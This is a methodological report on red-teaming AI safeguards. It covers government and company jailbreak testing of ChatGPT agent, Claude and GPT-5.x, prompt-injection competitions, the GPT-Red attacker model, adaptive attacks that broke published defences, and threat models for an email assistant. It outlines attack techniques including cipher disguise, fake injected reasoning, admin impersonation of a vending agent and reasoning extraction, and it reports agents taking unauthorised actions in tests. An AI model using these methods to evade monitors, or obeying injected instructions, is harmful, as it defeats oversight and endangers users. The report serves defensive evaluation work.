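According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack on the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably be banned before finishing. In a separate check, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester.

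OpenAI acknowledges that the institute worked with "resources and conditions that real-world attackers would not have access to". It says the access made testing more efficient, and that a malicious user without the institute's access and technical expertise would find some of the failures much harder to discover. This description is reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't estimate the separate effects of access and expertise.

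### Testers with less access

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent also covers testers outside government.

| Testers | Access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists with biosafety-related PhDs | Pre-release product and a scoring rubric | Not given | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | Not described | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
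| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguard prototypes, policy text and the monitor's reasoning | Four rounds, hours not given | Seven universal jailbreaks |

The specialists' 16 were submissions, while the institute's seven were universal jailbreaks. A submission was one or more conversations that the specialist scored against a rubric for one biological risk. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so a single one could produce dozens of successful submissions. The specialists also looked for universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they found.

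It is also unclear which total the 16 high-scoring submissions should be compared with, because the specialists considered only 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe. They sent the other 69 because they thought OpenAI should look at them, and in 25 of those the model had been too cautious. The 16 are 8.9% of all submissions, or 14.5% of the 110 if all of them came from that group. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed, so the number of real failures may be below 16.

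The specialists knew the scoring criteria, so they weren't pure black-box testers either. But as far as OpenAI reports, they couldn't see the monitor's reasoning or test one layer at a time.

Each of FAR.AI's three attacks beat some of the defences but not all. FAR.AI judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. The institute, with much deeper access, found attacks that worked universally. The deeper access may explain the difference, but so could a larger team with more time.

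### A serious attack on the released product

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's counterpart, also tested ChatGPT agent but looked for a different kind of failure. Early access helped it understand how the system worked, and it later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. Under certain circumstances, this could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The combined attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

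OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on. If CAISI made ten attempts and five worked, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%. Even a 19% success rate would be serious for an attack that can take over a user's accounts.

This case suggests that expertise can matter as much as access. OpenAI doesn't mention giving CAISI the monitor's reasoning or a version with weaker safeguards for this work. CAISI succeeded because its team understood both conventional software security and AI agents, and because it kept working on flaws that had looked harmless. It also used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. However, the early access may have saved CAISI time that an outside attacker would have needed.

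### Anthropic's version of combined access

Anthropic published its account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as OpenAI. It mainly covers testing of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Both government bodies tested several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

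The government testers received prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers and models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it as Anthropic added defences. Anthropic also gave them details of the safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, and its content policy, including specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria.

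During testing at Anthropic, the government testers could see the classifiers' scores directly. At OpenAI, the UK institute could instead read the monitor's reasons for a decision. The testers at Anthropic also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Scores suit automated searches, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this system used them.

Other attacks disguised harmful text with ciphers, split it into pieces that looked harmless, or falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the content. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching that attack, which is good evidence that the testing was useful to the company. However, the account doesn't include the number of attacks, their success rates or the hours spent, so no comparison supports its claim that deeper access led to more sophisticated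 discoveries.

### Engagements in 2026

For later testing of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK institute a version close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests. With six hours of expert work, the institute developed a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI didn't report in the model's system card whether the testers could read the monitor's reasoning.

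The access is clearer for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. OpenAI let the institute read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not appear to lower the model's scores on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

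Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting about five weeks before the system card came out. They too could see the monitor's reasoning and live labels. OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch but doesn't report how many there were. Publishing that number and the hours worked would have allowed a rough comparison between teams with similar access.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Early in testing, the best one let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite all the safeguards. After OpenAI added defences, that attack's success rate fell to zero, but the institute's testers kept finding other attacks.

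These results seem worse than those from 2025, when the later biological attacks required sophisticated techniques. But cyber misuse may be harder to block, since attackers and defenders often need the same help. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. It missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber cases. That could explain the faster jailbreaks even without any difference in access.

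A company can also give testers less access to a new model than to its predecessor. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested Mythos 5, the previous model, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In those tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. The institute noted that this set-up didn't reflect commercial use.

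### Why the effect of access is still unknown

These cases are good evidence that expert testers with deep access find real faults and that companies fix many of them. They don't show how many of those faults the testers would have found without that access, because no company gave a similar team only the ordinary product for the same number of hours. The teams that had less access also differed in skill, time and target.

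OpenAI also changed the system during testing. Improved safeguards may make an attack take longer in August than in May, even though the testers know more about them by then. Without a fixed version to retest, nobody can separate the effects of the changes to the safeguards and the testers' growing knowledge.

The companies also wrote most of the published accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the company posts for the findings. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The companies have reason to emphasise that they fixed the faults and that real attackers would have struggled to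 find them. Both claims may be true, but the published figures are too incomplete for outsiders to check them.

Some independent reporting is available. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, also reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Computer Weekly, citing the institute's own review of trends, reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. If testers gained deeper access over the same period, the safeguards may have improved by more than that rise suggests, but neither report compares levels of access.

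### A trial that could separate the effects

A controlled trial would vary the access and keep everything else the same. OpenAI has already run a controlled study in the same field, comparing novices' scores on a quiz about dangerous biological agents with and without ChatGPT agent. It calculated in advance how large an effect the study could detect, and found no sign of a large one. Participants always took the quiz without the product first, so practice could have affected their second score. A trial of access should avoid this by assigning people at random.

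The organisers could pair testers with similar experience and past results, then toss a coin to decide which member of each pair can read the safety monitor's reasoning. Everyone would have 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, using the same product, harmful requests and scoring rules. Testers couldn't share discoveries. A judge who didn't know which group a tester was in would check each attack on requests the tester hadn't seen.

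OpenAI couldn't change or patch the target until the last tester had finished, so the trial should use a version that the public can't reach. The organisers would record moderation flags without banning anyone, which would show whether privileged testers need fewer suspicious attempts.

How quickly testers succeed matters more than whether they eventually do. Computer Weekly reports that the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so with unlimited time both groups might succeed and the access would seem to make no difference. A 40-hour limit and a record of when each tester first succeeds would show whether access speeds up the work.

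Suppose 20% of testers succeed without the monitor's reasoning and 50% succeed with it. If the organisers ignored the pairing, the trial would need about 39 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. That comes to around 3,100 hours, which is feasible for a company that reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. If access raised the success rate from 20% to only 30%, the trial would need about 290 testers per group and over 23,000 hours. Pairing the testers well, or scoring each one on many separate requests, would reduce those numbers.

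A study could use the same testers to measure the effect of a second kind of access. With 80 people in four groups of 20, one group would get the monitor's reasoning, one a helpful-only model, one both and one neither. Comparing the 40 people who had the monitor's reasoning with the 40 who didn't would give its average effect, and the same calculation would work for the helpful-only model. Detecting an extra benefit of the same size from combining the two, beyond the sum of their separate effects, would take about four times as many people.

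Few teams have the institute's skills, so a trial with 80 testers would mostly measure the effect of access on less expert testers. To study the top teams, the organisers could give each team two comparable targets, with privileged access to only one, and randomise which target gets the access and which the team attacks first.

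## Whether privileged results bound what real attackers can do

The success rate of privileged testers is a maximum for real attackers only under certain conditions, which tests often fail to meet. Several published success rates turned out to be far below what a better attacker could achieve. The argument for treating the rate as a maximum is that if people who could see the target's replies and the scoring rules succeeded in only 5% of attempts, attackers who see neither should do worse. OpenAI argued along these lines when it said that malicious users would find some of the UK AI Security Institute's discoveries much harder to make.

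### The argument and its premises

A tester's success rate is an upper bound on an attacker's if three things are true:

- The tester can do everything the attacker can do.
- The tester is at least as skilled as the attacker and makes at least as much effort.
- The defences in the test are no stronger than those in the deployed product.

Extra information then can't hurt an ideal tester, meaning one who always finds the best attack that their information and budget allow. Let V(I) be the highest success rate anyone could achieve with information I, with effort and defences held fixed. If the tester knows everything the attacker knows and more, then

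V(I_tester) ≥ V(I_attacker),

because the tester can always ignore the extra information. Suppose a stranger who knows nothing about an inbox could fool the email assistant at most 20% of the time. A tester who has read the inbox could send the same message and also succeed 20% of the time, or use what they know to do better.

Because real testers aren't ideal, a tester's measured success rate, R, can be lower than the attacker's success rate, A. R is at most V(I_tester), the best possible rate for the tester, and A is at most V(I_attacker), which is no higher than V(I_tester). If the best possible rate is 60% for the tester and 20% for the attacker, a tester who reaches 5% hasn't ruled out an attacker reaching 15%. R is a safe bound on A only if the tester came close to their own best possible rate, or at least beat the attacker's.

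Extra information can even make an imperfect tester worse, as Sabbaghi and colleagues found when numerical scores confused the models they used.

### What the tester is allowed to do

Dziemian and colleagues describe the results of their prompt injection competition as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability", because participants knew more than a real attacker normally would. Participants could see the conversation, the target action and which tools the agent had used so far, but not the full definitions of those tools.

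In other ways, the participants could do less than a real attacker. They controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page, and the agent had a single turn to act on it. A real attacker could plant instructions in several places, or send a second email after seeing how the agent handled the first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore limit their claim to single-turn attacks, but an attacker who plants text in two places has an advantage even within one turn.

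The concealment rule was also stricter than some attackers need, since someone who wants to steal a file once may not care if the user finds out a minute later. Without that rule, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 would have been roughly four times as high.

It matters even more that the competition's success rates count every attempt, including first drafts, because a criminal can practise elsewhere and use only a finished attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who copies one of these attacks could therefore far exceed the competition's headline success rates, even without the participants' privileged information about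 the target.

The competition's rates describe how often a particular group of people succeeded while they were still looking for attacks, so they don't bound the chance that a given malicious email will work. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly.

### GPT-Red and the human testers

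A test of GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker model, suggests that the human participants fell far short of the best possible result. OpenAI built a copy of the competition and tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, one of the original targets. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The two percentages probably don't measure the same thing. The organisers' selection of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so humans beat GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the competition's 41 scenarios, or 32%. The 13% therefore isn't the share of scenarios in which any human succeeded. It isn't the competition's success rate per attempt either, because that rate was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

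Wallace and colleagues, in their paper on the same experiment, call the measure an average attack success rate, so the human figure is probably an average over human-written attacks. GPT-Red could practise in each scenario and submit its best attempt. OpenAI may also have used only some of the original scenarios. Comparing GPT-Red with the best human attack in each scenario would be fairer, and would probably show a smaller gap than 84% to 13%.

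GPT-Red could also get information that the humans lacked, such as token probabilities, so skill and effort may not explain the whole gap. The result still shows that an attacker could do much better than the human average against the same model in those scenarios, but not that an attacker with less information than the humans could do equally well.

GPT-5.5's result is more direct evidence on that point. It roughly matched the human average without practising on the target, which the humans had the chance to do. An attacker only slightly better than GPT-5.5 could therefore have exceeded the supposed bound without practising.

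The 50 most active of the competition's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote all the variants of the most widely effective attack template, which presented the situation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the same test with the same access could have made the models look safer.

The competition may also have ended too early to find a limit. Dziemian and colleagues report that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout. Some of the later successes were probably variations on known attacks, so the steady rise doesn't prove that participants were still finding new weaknesses, but it gives no sign that they were running out of working attacks.

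Results still depend on the attacker's skill when the tester is automated. OpenAI built an automated attacker to harden its Atlas browser, and says the attacker's training closely reflects how adaptive human attackers behave, because the model tries strategies, learns from the results and repeats what works. But attackers that use the same method can get very different results. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human testers, who may find kinds of attack that it doesn't try.

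### Defences that looked almost perfect

Developers' tests of their own defences can underestimate what attackers can do, even though these tests should be the most privileged, since developers know exactly how their defences work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and broke all of them. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

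Each defence added instructions to the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, put a filter around the model, or relied on a secret that the attacker supposedly didn't know. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one, and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting errors in the scoring.

One of their methods was an automated search in which a language model writes a malicious instruction, the software runs it on the defended system, and another model comments on the result and scores it from 1 to 10. The first model then improves the most promising attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection.

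| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting, which marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Model Armor, a Google filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard, another filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence tested against this attack would have appeared perfect, with a 0% attack success rate. The search succeeded in three-quarters of the same scenarios.

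According to Nasr and colleagues, the attack success rates first reported were low because the testing was weak. Some researchers reused attacks that had worked on earlier models, and others ran general-purpose attack programs with small budgets and didn't adapt them to the defence. Both groups had full access to their own defence but didn't use that access to design a better attack, so their results couldn't bound what a determined attacker would achieve.

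The search did considerably worse against GPT-5 Mini when it had one of the defences in the table, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to break those combinations too. The tests cover selected scenarios, and the percentages for different defences often come from different benchmarks, so the results don't show which defence is best.

### Human testers against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. The competition and the automated search shared 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence.

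| Attacker | Share of the 29 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The group reached 100% partly because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, while the search had only one run. But the individual results show how much a supposed upper bound depends on who does the testing. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and two of them did worse than the search. An owner who had hired only one of those two would have measured a success rate below 69% on a system that other people with the same access could break in every scenario.

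A success rate per attempt can also change for reasons unrelated to the defence. In one scenario, participants succeeded in 9.3% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and in 23.8% when the PromptGuard filter protected it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text is very unlikely to make the model easier to attack. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have improved between one version and the other.

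The strongest available tester can also change quickly. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that automated methods couldn't yet replace human experts. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that in its copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red substantially outperformed the average human attack. The two comparisons use different measures, so they don't show that automated methods now outperform the best human attackers. But the best tests of 2025 would have given a system's owner no assurance about attackers with the automated tools of 2026.

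### When the test leaves out defences

Tests without the product's full defences can overstate what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues write that a later exercise, in which GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3 onwards, "inflates the attack success rates compared to real attackers" because it leaves out system-level mitigations, the protections around the model. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters, which would have a similar effect.

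How much the defences left out of the test would lower the success rate depends on whether the attacker adapts to them. GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. Suppose the rate was exactly 4% and a filter catches 80% of the successful attacks. The same attacks would then succeed 0.8% of the time against the full product. But an attacker who can practise against both the model and the filter will look for attacks that get past both, and could achieve a success rate much closer to 4%.

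The PIGuard filter stopped every use of the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the automated search adapted and still succeeded 71% of the time. In scenarios where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 46 queries with PIGuard, compared with 13 without a defence. PIGuard also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

Dziemian and colleagues also switched off the reasoning step in most of their models, to make the comparison fair to models that don't have one. That may have made the targets easier to attack than the versions people use. In the one direct comparison, selected attacks worked on Kimi K2, an open model, 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. One comparison is too little evidence to say whether reasoning protects other models.

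The deployed product can also be less secure than the tested model. The UK AI Security Institute found configuration faults in OpenAI's product that let harmful content skip moderation, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. A company may connect the model to more tools after the test, which gives attackers more places to plant instructions and more harmful actions to trigger.

Wallace and colleagues' comment on inflation therefore only partly supports the argument that privileged results bound what real attackers can do. Missing defences tend to raise the measured rate, but it still isn't an upper bound if real attackers can use multi-turn attacks that the test excluded, or if someone develops a better attacker than GPT-Red.

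Attacks from a privileged test can also work on a live system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack worked despite the differences between the simulation and the real system, but this doesn't show how likely such an attack is, because an outsider would have had to build a similar simulation.

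### What it means when privileged testers fail

A privileged tester's failure to break a system is better evidence of safety than the same failure by an equally skilled black-box tester. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a practical attack exists, and that if one does, a black-box tester has a 70% chance of missing it and a privileged tester who works hard has a 20% chance.

| Tester who finds nothing | Chance of missing an existing attack | Remaining probability that an attack exists |
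|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 70% | 41% |
| Privileged, works hard | 20% | 17% |
| Privileged, tries only old attacks | 95% | 49% |

A privileged tester's failure is more informative than a black-box tester's because the privileged tester had a better chance of succeeding. The black-box tester may have failed for lack of information that an attacker could later obtain, some of which the privileged tester already has. But a privileged tester's failure provides almost no evidence if the tester tried only old attacks, which is essentially how many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had been tested.

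Giving the tester more information can't reduce the 17% to zero, because a skilled tester can still overlook an attack. Nasr and colleagues write that a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Confidence in a defence therefore has to come from serious, failed attempts to break it.

It is hard for an outsider to tell when a tester has done enough. One sign is that extra effort stops producing new successes, but this can also happen because the tester's method has reached its limit. Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well before its 800-query limit, yet human participants succeeded in all the scenarios it couldn't break. A failure is therefore more convincing when several testers with different methods all fail.

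### Kerckhoffs's principle

A second justification for privileged testing doesn't depend on predicting what attackers know today. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security should depend on the key because it is short and easy to change, while designs are hard to keep secret and hard to replace.

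Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power, because they want to measure the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. They recommend that AI companies give human testers details of any defences. On this view, a test with privileged information is realistic even if few attackers have that information now, because some may get it later.

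The objection is that AI defences differ from ciphers. A cipher can be secure when everything except its key is public, but a safety monitor has no equivalent of a key that makes it reliable against someone who knows exactly how it decides. Keeping its rules secret may therefore give real protection. An attacker who can't see why the monitor blocked a message has to guess what to change, and each wrong guess may lead to a ban. If each guess carried a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker who needed 46 guesses would have about a 9% chance of avoiding a ban.

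MELON, one of the 12 defences, gives a rough measure of how much protection secrecy can add. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a hidden request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing a malicious instruction. An attacker who knows about the second run can write an instruction that takes effect only during the first.

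Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore made the search fail about five times as often, but the defence was still weak because the search could find working attacks by chance.

The usual reply to the objection is that secrets leak. Employees change jobs, users persuade models to reveal their instructions, and attackers can learn a filter's rules by checking which messages it blocks. Attackers can also practise on a similar system they control, where nobody will ban them. The system's owner may not find out that a secret has leaked until someone uses it.

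Secrecy is still useful despite this reply, because it can delay attackers long enough for the owner to notice an attack and respond. Changing a monitor's rules often may also keep it effective against attackers who have learned an old version. But after a leak, results from testers who didn't know how the defence worked may no longer apply, while results from testers who did know remain relevant. Reporting both, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON, shows how much protection would be lost in a leak.

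## How to set a realistic threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that a test simulates, including what they want, know and can do, and what they would lose by failing. Owners need one to decide which of a tester's advantages are unrealistic, because one attacker may easily get something that another never could. For example, an employee may have helped write the safety monitor's rules, which a stranger can't read.

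### The procedure

It is best to start by choosing a harmful outcome and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, recommends this approach because a team that starts from attack techniques is less likely to find anything that matters in practice.

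The possible harms depend on what the system can do and where people use it. An email assistant that can only write summaries can't mark a message as read, so the deadline attack would have to work through the summary alone. If a small model can't decode encoded text such as base64, testing it against encoded attacks is probably a waste of time.

The owner can then describe the attacker by answering eight questions:

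1. Harm: what outcome does the owner want to prevent?
2. Goal: what is the attacker trying to achieve, and does it have to stay hidden?
3. Point of entry: what can the attacker write or change?
4. Knowledge: what do they know about the model, its defences and the victim?
5. Feedback: what do they learn after a failed attempt?
6. Skill: what can they do themselves, and what would they have to copy or buy?
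7. Budget: how much time, money and computing power do they have, and how many attempts does that allow?
8. Risk of detection: what might give them away, and what happens if it does?

A threat model should be specific enough to design a test around. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, concerns a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. An afternoon of testing would be too short for this threat model, and an attack costing $100,000 would be out of scope.

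The next step is to list every privilege the tester holds and ask whether this attacker has it, could obtain it, or could find a substitute that works nearly as well. If none of these is true, the realistic version of the test should leave that privilege out. If the attacker has only a weaker substitute, the tester should get that instead.

### Three attackers on the email assistant

Suppose three people want the same victim to miss a deadline, and each can reach the victim's AI assistant only by sending an email. The first is a stranger who can do nothing else. The second is a paying user of the same assistant who practises attacks on their own inbox. The third is an insider at the company that makes the assistant, who has its design documents but can't read customers' mail.

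| Field | Stranger | Paying user | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The victim's address and which assistant they use | Also how the assistant handles similar emails | Also the system prompt and the safety monitor's rules |
| Feedback | None, unless the victim replies | Summaries and tool calls from their own inbox | The same, plus documents that help explain a failure |
| Skill | Copies published attacks | Revises attacks after watching them fail | Designs attacks around the known defences |
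| Budget | A few emails | A subscription and several weeks | A subscription and several weeks |
| Risk of detection | The victim or a spam filter notices the email | Also a ban while practising | Also an internal investigation with few suspects |

The second table applies the test for privileges. It assumes that the assistant shows its users the tool calls but not the reasoning.

| Tester's privilege | Stranger | Paying user | Insider |
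|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the victim's inbox | Can only guess | Can practise on an invented inbox | Can practise on an invented inbox |
| Tool calls | Lacks them | Has them while practising | Has them while practising |
| Reasoning trace | Lacks it | Might extract it, or ask the assistant to explain itself | The same |
| Judge's verdict | Lacks it | Can check their own inbox | Can check their own inbox |
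| Safety monitor's rules | Lacks them | Can infer some from blocked messages | Has them |
| Freedom from bans | Has no account to lose | Can open new accounts, at a cost | Can open new accounts, at a cost |

Each column requires a different test. To imitate the stranger, testers write a message for an inbox they have never seen, send it once and hear nothing back. To imitate the paying user, they practise on a separate copy of the product, then send one finished attack to several unfamiliar inboxes. To imitate the insider, they do the same after reading the design documents. In the last two tests, the success rate should count only the finished attacks, since the victim never sees the practice attempts.

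A stranger can become a paying user by buying a subscription. An owner who sells the assistant to the public should therefore assume that attackers have at least a paying user's access. Testing only against a stranger without that access is realistic only if outsiders can't get the product.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a similar email assistant as an example. In its threat model, attackers with "some knowledge of the AI system" send hidden instructions to make the assistant pass on private company data. The example specifies the harm and the point of entry, but "some knowledge" could describe any of the three attackers here, who would need very different tests.

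Readers can use the same questions to judge which parts of a published threat model are realistic. Wallace and colleagues describe the threat model they used to train GPT-Red as tailored to a realistic attacker. GPT-Red can do much the same things as a stranger could. It can change one tool response, such as an email or a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own file of standing instructions.

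GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. A stranger could sometimes guess these but wouldn't see them. GPT-Red can practice on the target much as a paying user could, apart from the token probabilities. The threat model therefore limits the attacker to realistic changes but gives them more information than a stranger would have. That makes sense for training a robust model, but a success rate measured this way is a poor estimate of how often a stranger's attacks would succeed.

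### When the weights are public

White-box testing is realistic for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, run the model, read its reasoning and calculate gradients. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests should also assume the attacker can fine-tune the model, because a small amount of extra training is generally enough to break its safeguards. An attacker who can train the refusals away has little reason to search for a jailbreak.

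The argument is weaker when someone other than the attacker runs the model. If a company builds its email assistant on an open-weight model, the attacker can fine-tune their own copy but not the company's. They can practise on their copy with readable reasoning, unlimited attempts and no risk of a ban, but they still don't know the company's system prompt, its filters or what is in the victim's inbox. A realistic test would give testers full access to the bare model and only ordinary access to the product.

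Public reasoning can also be the attacker's target. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning traces limited to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They checked whether the trace contained secrets, harmful content or signs of following an injected instruction, regardless of the final answer. Longer traces were more likely to contain all three. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of prompt injection tests in which the trace showed no sign of following the injected instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as traces got longer.

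Wu and colleagues point out that how much a visible reasoning trace matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who hides instructions in an email wants the assistant to act on them, and gains little if the assistant only considers them in its reasoning. But a password or a set of dangerous instructions is just as valuable in the trace as in the answer. If the threat model includes an attacker who wants information, an owner who shows users the reasoning should therefore test the trace as an output.

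### Extracting hidden reasoning

Attackers can sometimes extract reasoning that a provider hides. Wu and colleagues cite a Gray Swan contest in which participants tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts, or on average at least once per 800 attempts. These were OpenAI's earliest reasoning models, so the result doesn't show how easy extraction is with current models.

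Extracting reasoning once in 800 attempts would be a poor substitute for a tester's access. A tester might read 50 traces in a day to find out why 50 attacks failed. An attacker would need about 40,000 attempts to see as many, and one who expected a ban after 20 attempts would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing any.

These figures assume that each extraction succeeds by chance, independently of the others. If one participant found a method that worked every time, anyone who learned it could read the reasoning in every conversation, and the tester's advantage would largely disappear. Wu and colleagues don't report whether any of the successful methods were reusable. Before assuming that the reasoning is secret, an owner should check for reusable methods, for example by rerunning known extraction attacks on the current product.

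A few leaked traces, or traces from a similar open model, might also show an attacker enough to imitate the target's reasoning. In one of GPT-Red's attacks, a malicious search result imitates the target's reasoning, including an invented policy that permits the harmful action. The target treated the text as its own earlier thinking and followed it. Wallace and colleagues report that this type of attack works reliably against a wide range of models.

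A paying user can also ask the assistant why it ignored a message. This may help the user improve the next attack, although Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests the answer is less useful if the assistant no longer has its earlier reasoning.

### What attackers learn from the results

A tester learns from a judge whether an attack worked, while a real attacker has to infer this from the attack's effects. In cybersecurity this is often easy. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) notes that a successful attacker usually gains access to a system or obtains secret data. A pass or fail verdict therefore gives a cyber tester little information that a real attacker would lack, but a written explanation of why an attack failed would still give the tester an advantage.

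Attackers benefit more from this feedback if they can try again. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of earlier attempts. Their model gives the attacker many attempts in the first kind and one in the second. For example, someone trying to crack a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but someone guessing passwords on a website may lock the account after a few failures.

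One study tested how much a small budget could improve a hacking agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model. The basic agent solved an average of 58% of 36 puzzles from a security competition for high-school students, with one attempt at each. Eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36, raised performance by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least about 81% of the puzzles. The most effective method had the model read each failed attempt and revise the task instructions before trying again.

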